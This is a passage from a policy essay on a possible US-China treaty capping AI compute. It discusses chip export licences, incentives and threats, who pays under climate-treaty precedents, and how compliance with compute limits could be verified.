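A compute treaty would repeat this mistake if it paid for each chip switched off. Chinese manufacturers could make large numbers of poor chips that few buyers want and collect money for leaving them idle. A one-off payment for closing a named plant that existed before talks began would be much harder to exploit, as would a payment for converting a factory to other products.

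### Export controls become licences

American policy on chips has changed direction several times since Washington imposed broad controls in October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for China, including the H20. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and then agreed to license them. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes the deal the administration struck that August, under which Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the Treasury 15 percent of their Chinese revenue. In December Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a 25 percent share. A month later the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

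Meanwhile, Beijing was telling companies to buy less. In September 2025 its internet regulator ordered technology firms to stop buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, days after the competition authority found that Nvidia had broken antitrust law. CEPA's *Goodbye Export Controls, Hello Chinese Import Controls* treats the two moves as a new kind of statecraft. The finding against Nvidia came on the day American and Chinese trade negotiators met in Madrid, so it could have been a bargaining tactic. Analysts quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *China’s US Chip Probes, Curbs Seen as More Than Just Trade Negotiation* (2025) warned Washington against assuming it was only that, and what happened to the H200 suggests they were right.

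By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Later reports put the limit at 100,000. In July, however, a Commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each in August, but H200s for China still made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue, according to 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) ("H200s Flow into China").

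Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, but did not explain why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that around 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The quarter's sales can't account for that many chips, since $2.4 billion would mean a price of only $4,000 each, so either most of the stock was unsold or the figure is too high. If the figure is right, the stock equals more than half the number of frontier chips China is known to own.

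That week it also became harder to get American compute the other way, by renting it abroad. A US rule in force since 19 November requires a licence for data centres anywhere in the world that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

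Chinese companies now face pressure from both Beijing and Washington. Beijing's import licences kept most of each company's H200 allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Washington's new rule makes it harder to use chips held outside the mainland. As of early December 2026, the H200 licences still exist, but Nvidia has no plans to ship anything under them.

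### What chip access is worth to China

Trump said the orders had not come because the Chinese "want to develop their own". According to the Fudan analysis, this is partly right, but the American conditions are also to blame. The chips have to pass through the United States for testing, which raises fears of tampering, and the revenue share would in effect mean paying Washington for permission to build Chinese infrastructure. The analysis concludes that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access. This is one university's view, but it is consistent with how the Chinese government has behaved.

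A chip-access clause in a treaty would be a clear case of conditional approval, since China would get chips only while it complied. To be worth much to China, the clause would have to drop the revenue share and the requirement to route chips through the United States, and it would have to guarantee access that a US president could not quickly revoke.

Chinese firms and the Chinese government also value the chips differently. The firms are short of compute and would buy them. The government wants customers for Huawei and other domestic suppliers, and imports reduce their sales. Some American advocates of selling chips to China exaggerate how much of the market foreign suppliers have lost. Phil Kerpen writes in The Washington Times that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell from 95 percent in 2022 to zero in 2025. But Fudan puts Chinese-made chips at just over 41 percent of shipments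 in 2025, so foreign suppliers must still have had most of the market.

The value of access depends mainly on whether China's own chip industry succeeds. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, estimates how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms, counting the compute those firms rent abroad as theirs.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
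|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional: Chinese firms rent compute from American companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict: no H200 licences, little smuggling or renting | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If the American total is the same under both policies, access would give China 3.4 times as much compute in 2030 in the slow case but only 1.7 times as much in the fast one. The Chinese government would concede a good deal for access if it privately doubted its own factories, but little if it were confident in them. It would be unlikely to admit such doubts in a negotiation.

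Beijing would probably value chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory more than finished AI chips, because they would help it make its own. Washington has good reason to refuse to supply the tools, since it could stop delivering chips if China cheated, but a lithography machine already in China would keep working even if the treaty collapsed.

### A reward made of the thing being limited

The Multilateral Fund paid for equipment that worked without CFCs, so each payment made the next cut in CFCs easier. Giving chips in exchange for limits on compute has the opposite effect. If the United States sent China a million H200s in return for signing, China's known stock would nearly double, and the ceiling would have to rise to accommodate them. As in Gan's model, the extra compute would also make cheating more tempting.

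A fixed ceiling on China's total stock would partly solve this problem. Imported chips would use up room that domestic chips would otherwise fill, so the clause would change who makes the chips but not how many China may have. The schedule proposed earlier, in which China's stock doubles in the first year, leaves room for 1.12 million more H100-equivalents. An H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as an H100, so ten licences for 75,000 chips each would fill two thirds of that room. Washington could issue the licences every three months, after each inspection, much as the World Bank paid for the CFC plants.

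Under that arrangement, China would get a faster and more certain supply of chips, but its own chipmakers would lose sales. Beijing may well refuse. The offer still wouldn't weaken the treaty, because an unused import allowance leaves the ceiling unchanged.

American politics would make it harder to offer chips in exchange for a deal, because the people who most want one are among the least willing to give up chips for it. Rhodium describes how supporters of pacing, including Anthropic, argue that the United States can safely slow down only if China does too, and therefore want tighter chip controls.

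### Substitutes for chips

Chips meant for inference, the work of running finished models, seem safer to offer, but in large numbers they could still support a large training run. The H20 was close to being such a chip. Its memory is faster than the H100's, which helps it answer users' questions, but it has only about 15 percent of the H100's peak arithmetic performance. A million H20s running at 40 percent of peak would still reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the loosest published limit on a training run, in about six and a half months. Developers also use inference for research, to generate training material and to run AI agents that write code. A treaty drafter should therefore count these chips by their real performance rather than their label.

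Rented compute is easier to control because the chips stay in a data centre with an American owner, who can see roughly how large each job is and can end the contract. This is close to ideal for a treaty, but it would let Washington switch off part of China's AI industry overnight, which is close to the worst case for China. China might accept rented compute as a supplement if it already considered its domestic stock of chips large enough.

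The United States could also offer access to its best models without releasing their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Chinese users would get the benefits without anyone in China training a rival. But a White House memorandum this year accused actors based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, and more access would make that easier. The offer is also less valuable than it once was, because the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent in March 2026 on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences, according to Stanford figures cited by Fudan.

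Tariff relief has the great advantage of adding no compute. On $300 billion of imports a year, a cut of ten percentage points would be worth about $30 billion a year, shared between Chinese exporters and American buyers. That is about 35 times the total of the four Montreal grants. But neither side expects a tariff promise to last. At their September summit, Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by just two months (García Herrero, 2026, *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*). A treaty would have to fix the tariff cut for as long as the cap lasts, which would need approval from Congress.

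### The case for a threat

Some proposals rely on punishment instead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it "permanently in second place". They conclude that Washington should be ready to threaten throttling to get a deal that binds both countries.

On this logic, Beijing compares a deal with what it expects without one. Suppose it values continued racing at 10 and a pacing deal made while it is in second place at 6. Washington can make the deal worth more than 10 by adding rewards, or make racing worth less than 6 by cutting China off. Unlike an offer of chips, the threat of a cutoff gives China no extra compute, and if it works, Washington never has to carry it out.

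However, a country that signs under threat is still second, which was its original complaint, and it has a new reason to cheat. In an earlier essay, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) proposed that the two governments jointly back the world's best AI laboratory, so that neither would come second. But a Congress that objects to selling China chips is unlikely to agree to share a laboratory. A schedule of ceilings that narrows the gap is a more modest answer, and a threat would probably need something like it to succeed.

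Beijing might not believe the threat. In 2025 both governments escalated trade restrictions quickly and then negotiated them away, and China's strongest leverage was its control of rare-earth exports. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that the Trump administration then held back new controls for fear of upsetting the truce. Rhodium likewise expects fear of retaliation to keep Washington from committing fully to either policy. However, the Commerce Department issued the November rule on rented compute days before Trump met Xi, which is evidence that the threat is credible.

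"Throttling" could mean restricting chips and compute or restricting trade in general. A threat limited to compute is more believable, because it costs American consumers little and builds on existing rules. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would double the American advantage in 2027, from 6:1 to 12:1. By 2030, it estimates, the advantage would be 17:1 if Chinese chipmaking disappoints, but only 5:1 if it goes well. The threat is therefore strongest in the next year or two, and carrying it out would weaken it later by pushing Beijing to build up its own chip industry. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) made that objection to chip bans before any H200 was on offer. A general threat to trade would hurt China more and last longer, but it would also hurt Americans, and China could restrict trade in return.

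Chinese strategists may also see the demand itself as a trap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* reports that leading Chinese military thinkers describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they blame Soviet concessions for weakening the Soviet Union. The article favours maximum pressure, but its evidence could just as easily support the opposite advice, because a leader who thinks concessions weakened the Soviet Union will be reluctant to make one in public under an American ultimatum.

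Washington may need less from China than the threat implies. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that the idea that China would win the race if America paced itself misreads Beijing's capabilities, and compares it to the Cold War panic over Soviet missiles that turned out not to exist. If that is correct, the United States could slow down somewhat while it negotiated. The argument is more convincing for a short pause than for a treaty lasting many years, because even a slow follower would have time to catch up.

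Under the Montreal Protocol, members agreed not to trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and the Fund paid countries that joined. The trade ban covered only those chemicals, applied to every outsider, and ended when a country joined. A compute treaty could work the same way. Members would sell advanced chips, memory and rented compute only to other members, within each buyer's ceiling, so signing would end the controls for China and leaving would bring them back.

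For that to persuade Beijing, the American president would have to stop trading the same controls for other things. Bauerle Danzman argues that the current administration prefers deals to fixed rules because fixed rules limit what it can bargain with. A chip clause would be a fixed rule, and the administration that would have to offer it has twice agreed to relax its controls in exchange for a share of the sales.

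## Deciding who pays

China has given poorer countries billions of dollars for climate projects but has never accepted a duty to do so. A compute agreement would raise the same issue, because somebody would have to pay for both poorer countries' access to computing power and the inspectors. China's climate record suggests it would give aid on its own terms and refuse to be listed as a donor country. But it does pay large dues to the UN, which requires them from every member.

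### A duty for some, a gift from others

Under Article 9.1 of the Paris Agreement, developed countries "shall provide financial resources" to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. Under Article 9.2, other parties, including China, "are encouraged to provide or continue to provide such support voluntarily". If Germany paid for a solar farm in Kenya, it would be meeting a legal duty, but the same payment from China would be voluntary.

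Chinese negotiators firmly defend the 1992 definitions of developed and developing countries. At the 2024 climate conference in Baku, Zhao Yingmin, the head of China's delegation, said that China would keep to those definitions and make only voluntary contributions. Zhao told S&P Global's *COP29* (2024) that climate finance from developed countries "is not charity, not a gift. It is their duty."

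A country that gives voluntarily chooses the recipients, the projects and the amount, and can stop whenever it likes. Developed countries must also report their support every two years, while other countries need not. A duty to pay would also weaken China's claim to be a developing country.

Even developed countries don't each owe a specific sum, because Article 9.1 of the Paris Agreement sets no amount and does not divide the cost among them. If one stops paying, the others have no duty to make up the difference. They therefore don't have to replace American climate finance, all of which President Trump has revoked.

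### The Baku goal

In 2009 developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020, a target they first met in 2022. In Baku, governments had to agree on a larger goal, and developed countries wanted China and other newly rich states to share the cost. The outcome is in four paragraphs of UNFCCC's *New collective quantified goal on climate finance* (2024):

- Paragraph 7 calls on "all actors" to raise finance for developing countries to at least $1.3 trillion a year by 2035, from public and private sources.
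- Paragraph 8 sets a goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead".
- Paragraph 9 encourages developing countries to contribute "on a voluntary basis".
- Paragraph 10 affirms that paragraphs 8 and 9 do not affect any party's "development or recipient status".

An earlier UNFCCC draft proposed a goal of $250 billion and invited developing countries to make additional contributions "to or supplementing" it. Negotiators dropped that phrase, so the final text leaves open whether a Chinese grant to Kenya counts towards the final goal of $300 billion.

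Money that passes through development banks counts toward the goal, whoever supplied it. Previously, governments usually counted only the part attributed to developed countries. If a bank lends $10 billion for climate projects and developed countries account for 70 percent of its funding, $7 billion would count under the old method and all $10 billion counts under the new one. The total rises by $3 billion without anyone giving more. China's contributions through these banks grew from about $500 million a year in 2013–16 to nearly $4 billion in 2022, according to Dialogue Earth's *Will China lead on global climate finance within a shifting world order?* (2025). China can therefore help to meet the goal without being listed as a contributor.

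China supported the bank rule, which India criticised. On the last night, when India threatened to block the deal, Chinese negotiators went from huddle to huddle to save it, and they applauded when it passed. The deal suited China well but poorer countries less, because $300 billion a year is far below the $455–584 billion a year that their own climate plans call for. Developed countries mobilised $136.7 billion in 2024, according to *Five Things to Watch on Climate Finance at COP31* (Thwaites, 2026). Finance would have to grow by more than 7 percent a year to reach $300 billion by 2035, without contributions from the United States.

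### How much China gives

Vice premier Ding Xuexiang told the Baku conference that China had "provided and mobilized" more than 177 billion yuan (about $24.5 billion) for other developing countries since 2016, according to CGTN's *Full Text* (2024). Chinese officials had previously spoken of "South–South cooperation" and put their climate aid at 1.2 billion yuan, so the new figure was almost 150 times larger. Ding used the wording that developed countries use for their own climate finance, but he did not accept their duty to provide it.

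The government did not explain how it arrived at the number, and left it out of the transparency report it sent to the UN a few weeks later. Outside researchers have made their own estimates.

| Estimate | Period | Average per year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | 2016–24 | about $2.8 billion | "Project funds", by an unpublished method |
| E3G | 2015–21 | about $3 billion | Bilateral money and money through multilateral institutions |
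| WRI | 2013–22 | about $4.5 billion | Both of these, plus export credits and the private money they attract |

The World Resources Institute (WRI) uses the method that the OECD applies to developed countries, so its figure is the best one for comparisons. But the method counts a $100 million loan at market rates the same as a $100 million grant, even though the borrower must repay the loan with interest. Chinese finance consists largely of loans, so the total overstates how generous China is.

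E3G's *China's climate-related finance to developing countries* concludes that $3 billion a year puts China well among the top OECD members. The Center for Global Development found that China gave that much bilateral climate finance a year in 2017–21, twice the United States' $1.5 billion (GPS Daily, 2024). But China's bilateral finance fell from over $6 billion in 2017 to under $1 billion in 2021, and its treaty partners could not object because China had never promised to maintain it.

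Even when China promises money, it can be slow to deliver. Seven years after launching a $3.1 billion fund for South–South climate cooperation, Beijing had delivered only 10 percent of it, according to *Follow the Money* by Tsang, Schäpe and Hackbarth. China's $207 million biodiversity fund had supported just $1.2 million of projects by mid-2025.

In 2024 Chinese companies committed about $58 billion to clean-energy factories abroad, more than twice what the government says it provided and mobilised in aid over nearly nine years. These factories may do more for the climate than the aid does, but companies build them where they expect a profit, which is seldom in the poorest countries.

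### Belém and Antalya

The dispute over who pays continued at the next two conferences, but nobody's obligations changed. At COP30 in Belém in 2025, developing countries wanted talks solely on the duty in Article 9.1. They got a two-year work programme on 9.1 "in the context of Article 9 of the Paris Agreement as a whole", which lets developed countries raise the role of voluntary contributors too. Governments also set a new target for adaptation finance, to be met by 2035. Developing countries had asked for 2030, according to Dialogue Earth.

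At COP31 in Antalya last month, developed countries used the climate finance work programme to press for "new contributors", and Switzerland proposed a separate strand of talks on finding them. China and its allies in the BASIC group wanted the programme to focus on developed countries, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 12 November 2026* (2026). *Climate Finance Work Programme must focus on implementing article 9.1* (Raman, 2026) reports that the G77 and China went further and asked for talks on sharing the burden among Annex II countries alone.

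Governments finally agreed to hold the climate finance talks in 2027 and 2028, in a "non-punitive and non-prescriptive manner". In *Climate finance work programme successfully secured over 2027-2028*, Palmuu (2026) calls this a big win for developing countries. The article is for Third World Network, which campaigns on their behalf. The agreement secures only two more years of discussion, and governments left a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation finance undecided.

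### Whether China should pay

The case for requiring China to pay rests on its total wealth and emissions. WRI estimates that China gave 6.1 percent as much climate finance as developed countries did in 2013–22, while its economy averaged more than a quarter of the size of theirs combined. Van Schaik and colleagues add that European governments find it hard to justify climate spending to voters who see China as a superpower and want more money for defence, so China's exemption may reduce what Europe gives.

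China's defenders point to its lower income per head and to other countries' larger past emissions. A rule that charged only countries with above-average cumulative emissions per head would exempt China for about another ten years. In *China is already paying substantial climate finance, while US is global laggard*, Colenbrander (2023) argues that critics of China are targeting the wrong country, and the American withdrawal has strengthened that argument.

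Much of China's caution comes from how much it might have to pay. If developed countries and China split the $300 billion by size of economy, China would owe roughly $70 billion a year, about 15 times what WRI estimates it has been giving. That seems too much for a country with China's income per head, but its present exemption from any duty is also hard to justify. A fair formula would consider both total and average income.

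The UN already uses a formula to divide its regular budget among members. It starts from each member's share of world income and gives a discount to countries with below-average income per head. China's share rose from 12 percent in 2019–21 to 20 percent in 2025–27, just behind the American share of 22 percent. China accepted the increase and still calls itself a developing country. In climate talks, it apparently resists a list that would separate it from other developing countries more than it resists compulsory payment.

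### Who would pay the inspectors

Inspections would be the smaller of the two costs in a compute agreement. Suppose they cost $500 million a year, more than twice what the International Atomic Energy Agency's regular budget provides for nuclear inspections. If the United States and China paid the full amount, each country's share would depend on the formula used to divide it.

| Basis for the split | United States | China |
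|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $250 million | $250 million |
| Ratio of their UN dues | $262 million | $238 million |
| Size of economy | $305 million | $195 million |
| Chips owned, at 9 to 1 | $450 million | $50 million |
| Chips owned, at 3.3 to 1 | $385 million | $115 million |

Either government could afford the whole sum, so who pays matters mainly because it affects who controls the inspections. Neither China nor Congress would trust inspectors paid by the other side. China therefore has a reason to pay that it lacks in climate finance, where a larger contribution would give it little extra protection.

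A fee per chip is probably the best basis. It would apply to every country that owns advanced chips, so nobody would have to decide which countries count as developed, and China's share would rise automatically as its stock grew. China's bill would more than double in three years under the schedule of ceilings proposed earlier. Raising $500 million from the world's 20.2 million frontier chips would take about $25 per chip, less than a thousandth of the purchase price. The United States might object to paying most of the cost, but it would do so only because it owned most of the chips.

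Voluntary funding would be dangerous because a government that disliked an inspector's findings could cut its contribution. Compulsory dues are safer but not foolproof, since the United States has repeatedly withheld money it owed the UN. The treaty should require the fee to be paid a year in advance and another year's budget to be held in reserve, so that neither country could stop inspections by missing a payment.

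### Who would pay for poorer countries' access

Poorer countries would want something in return for accepting limits on a technology they have barely begun to use. An International Monetary Fund index of AI readiness gives advanced economies an average score of 0.68 and low-income countries 0.32. Buying poorer countries 100,000 H100s, half a percent of the world's frontier chips, would cost about $3 billion at $30,000 each, not counting buildings and electricity. China gives about that much in climate finance each year.

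China would probably respond by offering more of its own programmes, such as training places and open models, perhaps through its new World AI Cooperation Organization. *Experts praise Beijing's role in bridging global AI divide* (Yang, 2026) reports that China opened an AI centre for the BRICS countries in 2024 and that Chinese companies helped Laos build the first large language model in Lao a year later. Alex Gakuru, a Kenyan technology-law specialist, told Yang that China's approach is "not aid-dependent but partnership-based". The article appeared in the state newspaper *China Daily*, but the Lao model is a real benefit that an American company had little commercial reason to provide.

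Recipients could plan around an assessed contribution, which a formula sets and the treaty makes compulsory, and other parties could see whether China had paid. The value of China's present offers is much harder to measure. An open model might have cost $50 million to train, but giving it to one more country costs nothing, and its developer may have released it anyway to win customers. If Beijing could choose how to value such gifts, it might claim a very large total without supplying any chips. Washington could do the same with free subscriptions to American chatbots.

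Drafters could avoid this problem by setting contributions in compute. If each country had to reserve 1 percent of its chips for users in poorer countries, the United States would supply about 101,000 chips and China about 11,000. The chips could stay in monitored data centres while foreign users used them free of charge, and inspectors could count the hours delivered. China could present its share as South–South cooperation and could still add training courses and open models.

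The treaty should also copy paragraph 10 of the Baku decision and declare that contributing has no effect on any country's development status. The United States would lose nothing by including this declaration, and without it Beijing might reject even an 11,000-chip contribution for fear of what it would be asked to do next under other treaties.

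## Deciding how compliance is checked

Since 2009 China has accepted more outside checking of its climate data, but on terms that let it choose some of its own reporting rules and avoid visits by foreign experts. Two serious errors in Chinese environmental figures came to light in other ways, one through a domestic economic census and the other through air samples from South Korea and Japan. A compute treaty would need stricter checks, and how much stricter depends mainly on how low it sets the threshold for banning training runs.

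### From Copenhagen to Cancún

The dispute goes back to the 2007 conference in Bali, where developing countries agreed to take "measurable, reportable and verifiable" climate actions, supported by money and technology from abroad. China took this to mean that other governments could verify an action only if they had helped pay for it. Since China paid for most of its climate policy itself, other governments could have checked very little of it under this interpretation.

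Dialogue Earth notes that the United States had pressed China for years over verifying its data. In Copenhagen in 2009, the United States made its support for the $100 billion finance goal depend on transparency from all major economies. On the last evening, President Obama settled the wording with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. Under the Copenhagen Accord, actions with foreign support would face international verification. China would check its other actions itself and report on them every two years, subject to "international consultations and analysis" that respected national sovereignty. This wording allowed Obama to say that outsiders would examine China's figures, while premier Wen Jiabao could still deny that anyone would inspect China.

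A year later, in Cancún, governments agreed that the process would be "non-intrusive, non-punitive and respectful of national sovereignty". Experts would analyse each report in consultation with the country that wrote it, and could not discuss whether its policies were appropriate. Developed countries accepted a stricter process called "international assessment and review".

The gentler process was also slow. The first reports were due in December 2014, but China submitted its report on 12 January 2017, according to UNFCCC's *Technical analysis of the first biennial update report of China*. The experts gave China their draft findings that August, China commented in November, and they finished the text "in consultation with China" in March 2018 (UNFCCC 2018). By then, the emissions inventory they were checking, which covered 2012, was more than five years old. China also reported inventories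 for only seven of the 25 years from 1994 to 2018, according to Gao, Ma and colleagues' *Introduction of Chinese First BTR and Expert Review*.

### What every country must report now

Article 13 of the Paris Agreement put all countries into one system. According to ICAT (2021), an initiative that supports climate reporting, every party must report regularly, go through a technical expert review and take questions from other governments. China lost its separate process but kept its main safeguard, the language about sovereignty and non-intrusive checks, which now protects every party.

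Governments wrote the detailed rules in Katowice in 2018. According to ICAT (2022), these rules tightened inventory methods and required more frequent and detailed reports. A developing country may follow an easier version of certain rules if it "needs flexibility", and it decides for itself whether it does. It must name each flexibility it uses, explain what stops it from meeting the full rule, and estimate when it will improve. Reviewers are not allowed to question that choice or ask whether the country could have met the full rule.

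This resembles self-declaration at the WTO, except that a country can choose only from a fixed menu. The table shows the main items and what China chose, based largely on the Chinese government's *First Biennial Transparency Report on Climate Change* (2024).

| | Full rule | Easier version | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | Seven | At least three | Six |
| Annual data from | 1990 | 2020 | 2020, plus 2005 as base year |
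| Age of latest data | Two years | Three years | Three years |
| Sources small enough to leave out | Under 0.05% of national emissions | Under 0.1% | Left out a few minor sources |
| Quality-control plan | Required | Encouraged | Checks, but no plan |
| Emissions projections | Required | Encouraged | None |
| Expert visit for the first report | Required | Review from elsewhere | Review from elsewhere |

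(A cap in tonnes also applies to small sources. The gas China left out is nitrogen trifluoride, which factories use to make chips and flat screens.)

### China's first report and its review

China submitted this report on schedule at the end of 2024, according to Xinhua's *China submits documents on tackling climate change to UN* (2025). The report put the country's 2021 emissions at 13.0 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, 4.3 percent more than in 2020. Chen presented this figure to other governments in June in *Facilitative Multilateral Consideration of Progress* (2026). By July 2026, 134 governments had reported and some 60 had not, according to UN Climate Change (2026), which also says that China has begun helping to train officials from other developing countries.

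China's reasons for using the flexibilities are only partly convincing. UNFCCC's *A compilation of questions to* (2026) contains its written answers to other governments. When Japan and the EU asked why its data were three years old, China blamed slow statistics and its huge number of emission sources. But its statistics bureau publishes the yearly change in carbon intensity by the end of February. A full inventory needs far more detail, but it probably doesn't take a third year to prepare. China also said its second report would again contain no projections, and asked for money and technical support to develop them.

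In September 2025, seven experts from Russia, Norway, Japan, El Salvador, Brazil, Cuba and Türkiye spent a week reviewing the report, after sending China more than 80 questions. The exchange did some good, because Gao and colleagues, who work for Chinese government institutes, concluded that China should in future explain missing information instead of "skipping" it.

Questions from other governments were less effective on the most important point. In April 2026 Canada asked about the new carbon-intensity method that had brought China close to its five-year target. China answered with a list of emission sources that includes fuels used as raw material for ammonia and methanol but leaves out cement. Myllyvirta's reconstruction of the new measure excludes those fuels and includes cement, so China seems to have described the measure used in its 2024 report instead of the one Canada asked about.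 China's next report, due by the end of December, may settle the matter.

Outsiders could spot the change because China publishes overlapping figures. Anyone can multiply its coal, oil and gas use by the official emission factors and compare the result with the reported total. Myllyvirta also used data that China had sent to the International Energy Agency, which show that the use of fuels as raw material grew by 29 percent between 2018 and 2021, while the chemical industry's reported process emissions grew by only 13 percent. A compute treaty should require overlapping declarations too. If a government had to report chip purchases, electricity use and computing hours separately, it would have to falsify all three consistently to hide a breach.

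### Coal that the statistics missed

In 2015 China's National Bureau of Statistics revised its coal figures for every year since 2000. It raised the 2012 figure by about 600 million tonnes, or 17 percent, which was more than 70 percent of annual US coal use. A national economic census had found small factories and local firms that the earlier statistics missed.

A warning had come in 2012, when Guan and colleagues compared China's national energy statistics with the sum of the provinces' own figures and found that the two implied carbon dioxide emissions for 2010 that differed by 1.4 billion tonnes. They could not tell which total was closer to the truth. The census later moved the national figure towards the provincial one.

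The effect on emissions was smaller than the effect on coal, because another error had the opposite effect. Liu and colleagues (2015) tested 602 samples of Chinese coal and found that it released much less carbon per tonne than the standard international emission factors indicate. They estimated that China's 2013 emissions were 14 percent lower than an earlier international database had shown.

The timing of China's correction is evidence against deliberate concealment, because China published it in the months before the Paris conference, when it could only cause embarrassment. But an honest mistake of that size would be enough to defeat a compute cap. If China undercounted its 1.12 million known frontier chips by 17 percent, it would miss about 190,000. Running at 40 percent of an H100's peak speed, those chips could perform 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold in the loosest published ban, in five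 months.

### A banned gas in the air

The second error was a crime, the unreported production of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. China had closed its main CFC plants in 2007, and countries were reporting almost no new production of the gas. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling only half as fast as before. Annual global emissions must have risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, since 2012. CFC-11 has no natural source, so somebody was probably making it again.

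Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency soon found evidence that 18 Chinese companies were using the gas to make foam. Chinese inspectors checked more than a thousand firms that summer and found the gas at about ten.

Rigby and colleagues (2019) then located much of the source using two monitoring stations downwind of China, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. Each station measures how much CFC-11 is in the air. The researchers used weather models to trace the path each air sample had taken, then calculated which pattern of emissions on the ground best fit all the readings.

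The best fit showed emissions from eastern China rising from about 6,400 tonnes a year in 2008–12 to 13,400 in 2014–17, mostly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That increase accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The researchers could not locate the source of the rest, because much of the world has no suitable monitoring stations. China tightened enforcement, and Park and colleagues reported in 2021 that emissions from the region had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year by 2019.

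China's reporting system would have struggled to find this illegal production. China told Canada that it identifies producers of fluorinated gases mainly through an annual survey, which an illegal factory would not fill in. The stations did not need China's permission or data, and their evidence was hard to dismiss as one rival's accusation.

The method works less well for carbon dioxide, which forests and soils also absorb and release. China says it has compared its inventory with published air measurements but found them too uncertain to use. A large data centre falls somewhere between the two gases in how hard it is to detect. It gives off heat and draws a great deal of power, but so do many other buildings.

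### What inspectors could use now

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the checking of a compute treaty into three jobs: preventing known chips from being used to break the rules, tracking new chips as factories make them, and finding hidden chips. The table combines their review of eight proposals with readiness ratings from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) for the most similar of its 20 mechanisms.

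| Check | Proposals that include it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors in data centres | 7 of 8 | Usable now |
| Registry of chips and their locations | 7 of 8 | Near term |
| Monitoring of power use | 5 of 8 | Usable now for rough detection |
| Verification built into chips | 4 of 8 | Needs research |
| Cryptographic proof of what a developer trained | 4 of 8 | Needs research |

Chips that count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, according to estimates that Ansari cites. A treaty signed next year would therefore have to rely on people, power meters and records. Cloud companies already record chip-hours and power use for billing. In one test, software that analysed such data identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested the software against developers who try to disguise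 their work.

Inspectors can also check a declared training run by repeating part of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, with a record of the data used in between. An inspector picks one interval, starts from the earlier copy, and reruns the training to see whether it produces the later copy. This would show whether the declared run happened, but not whether the developer was training something else on other chips. Nobody has yet made the method secure enough for a treaty.

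The treaty would have to add up all the compute that goes into a model, since a developer could otherwise stay under the limit by splitting the work. In Ansari's example, a developer could in theory disguise the training of BLOOM, a model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, as 58 runs of 10²² FLOP each.

Checking a chip's location would be fairly cheap. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. A few dozen servers could cover the system for less than $1 million over several years. But most of the best chips are American, and in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20. Beijing would be more likely to accept devices attached outside the chip, which both governments could take apart.

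### Finding hidden sites

None of these checks helps with an undeclared data centre. The next table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of what satellites can see, and adds how long each site, running at 40 percent of peak performance, would take to break the strictest and the loosest published ban.

| H100s at the site | Power | What is visible from above | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
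|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 9½ months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant too big for the building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 4 weeks | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing unusual; fits in a 12-metre container | 9½ months | 790 years |

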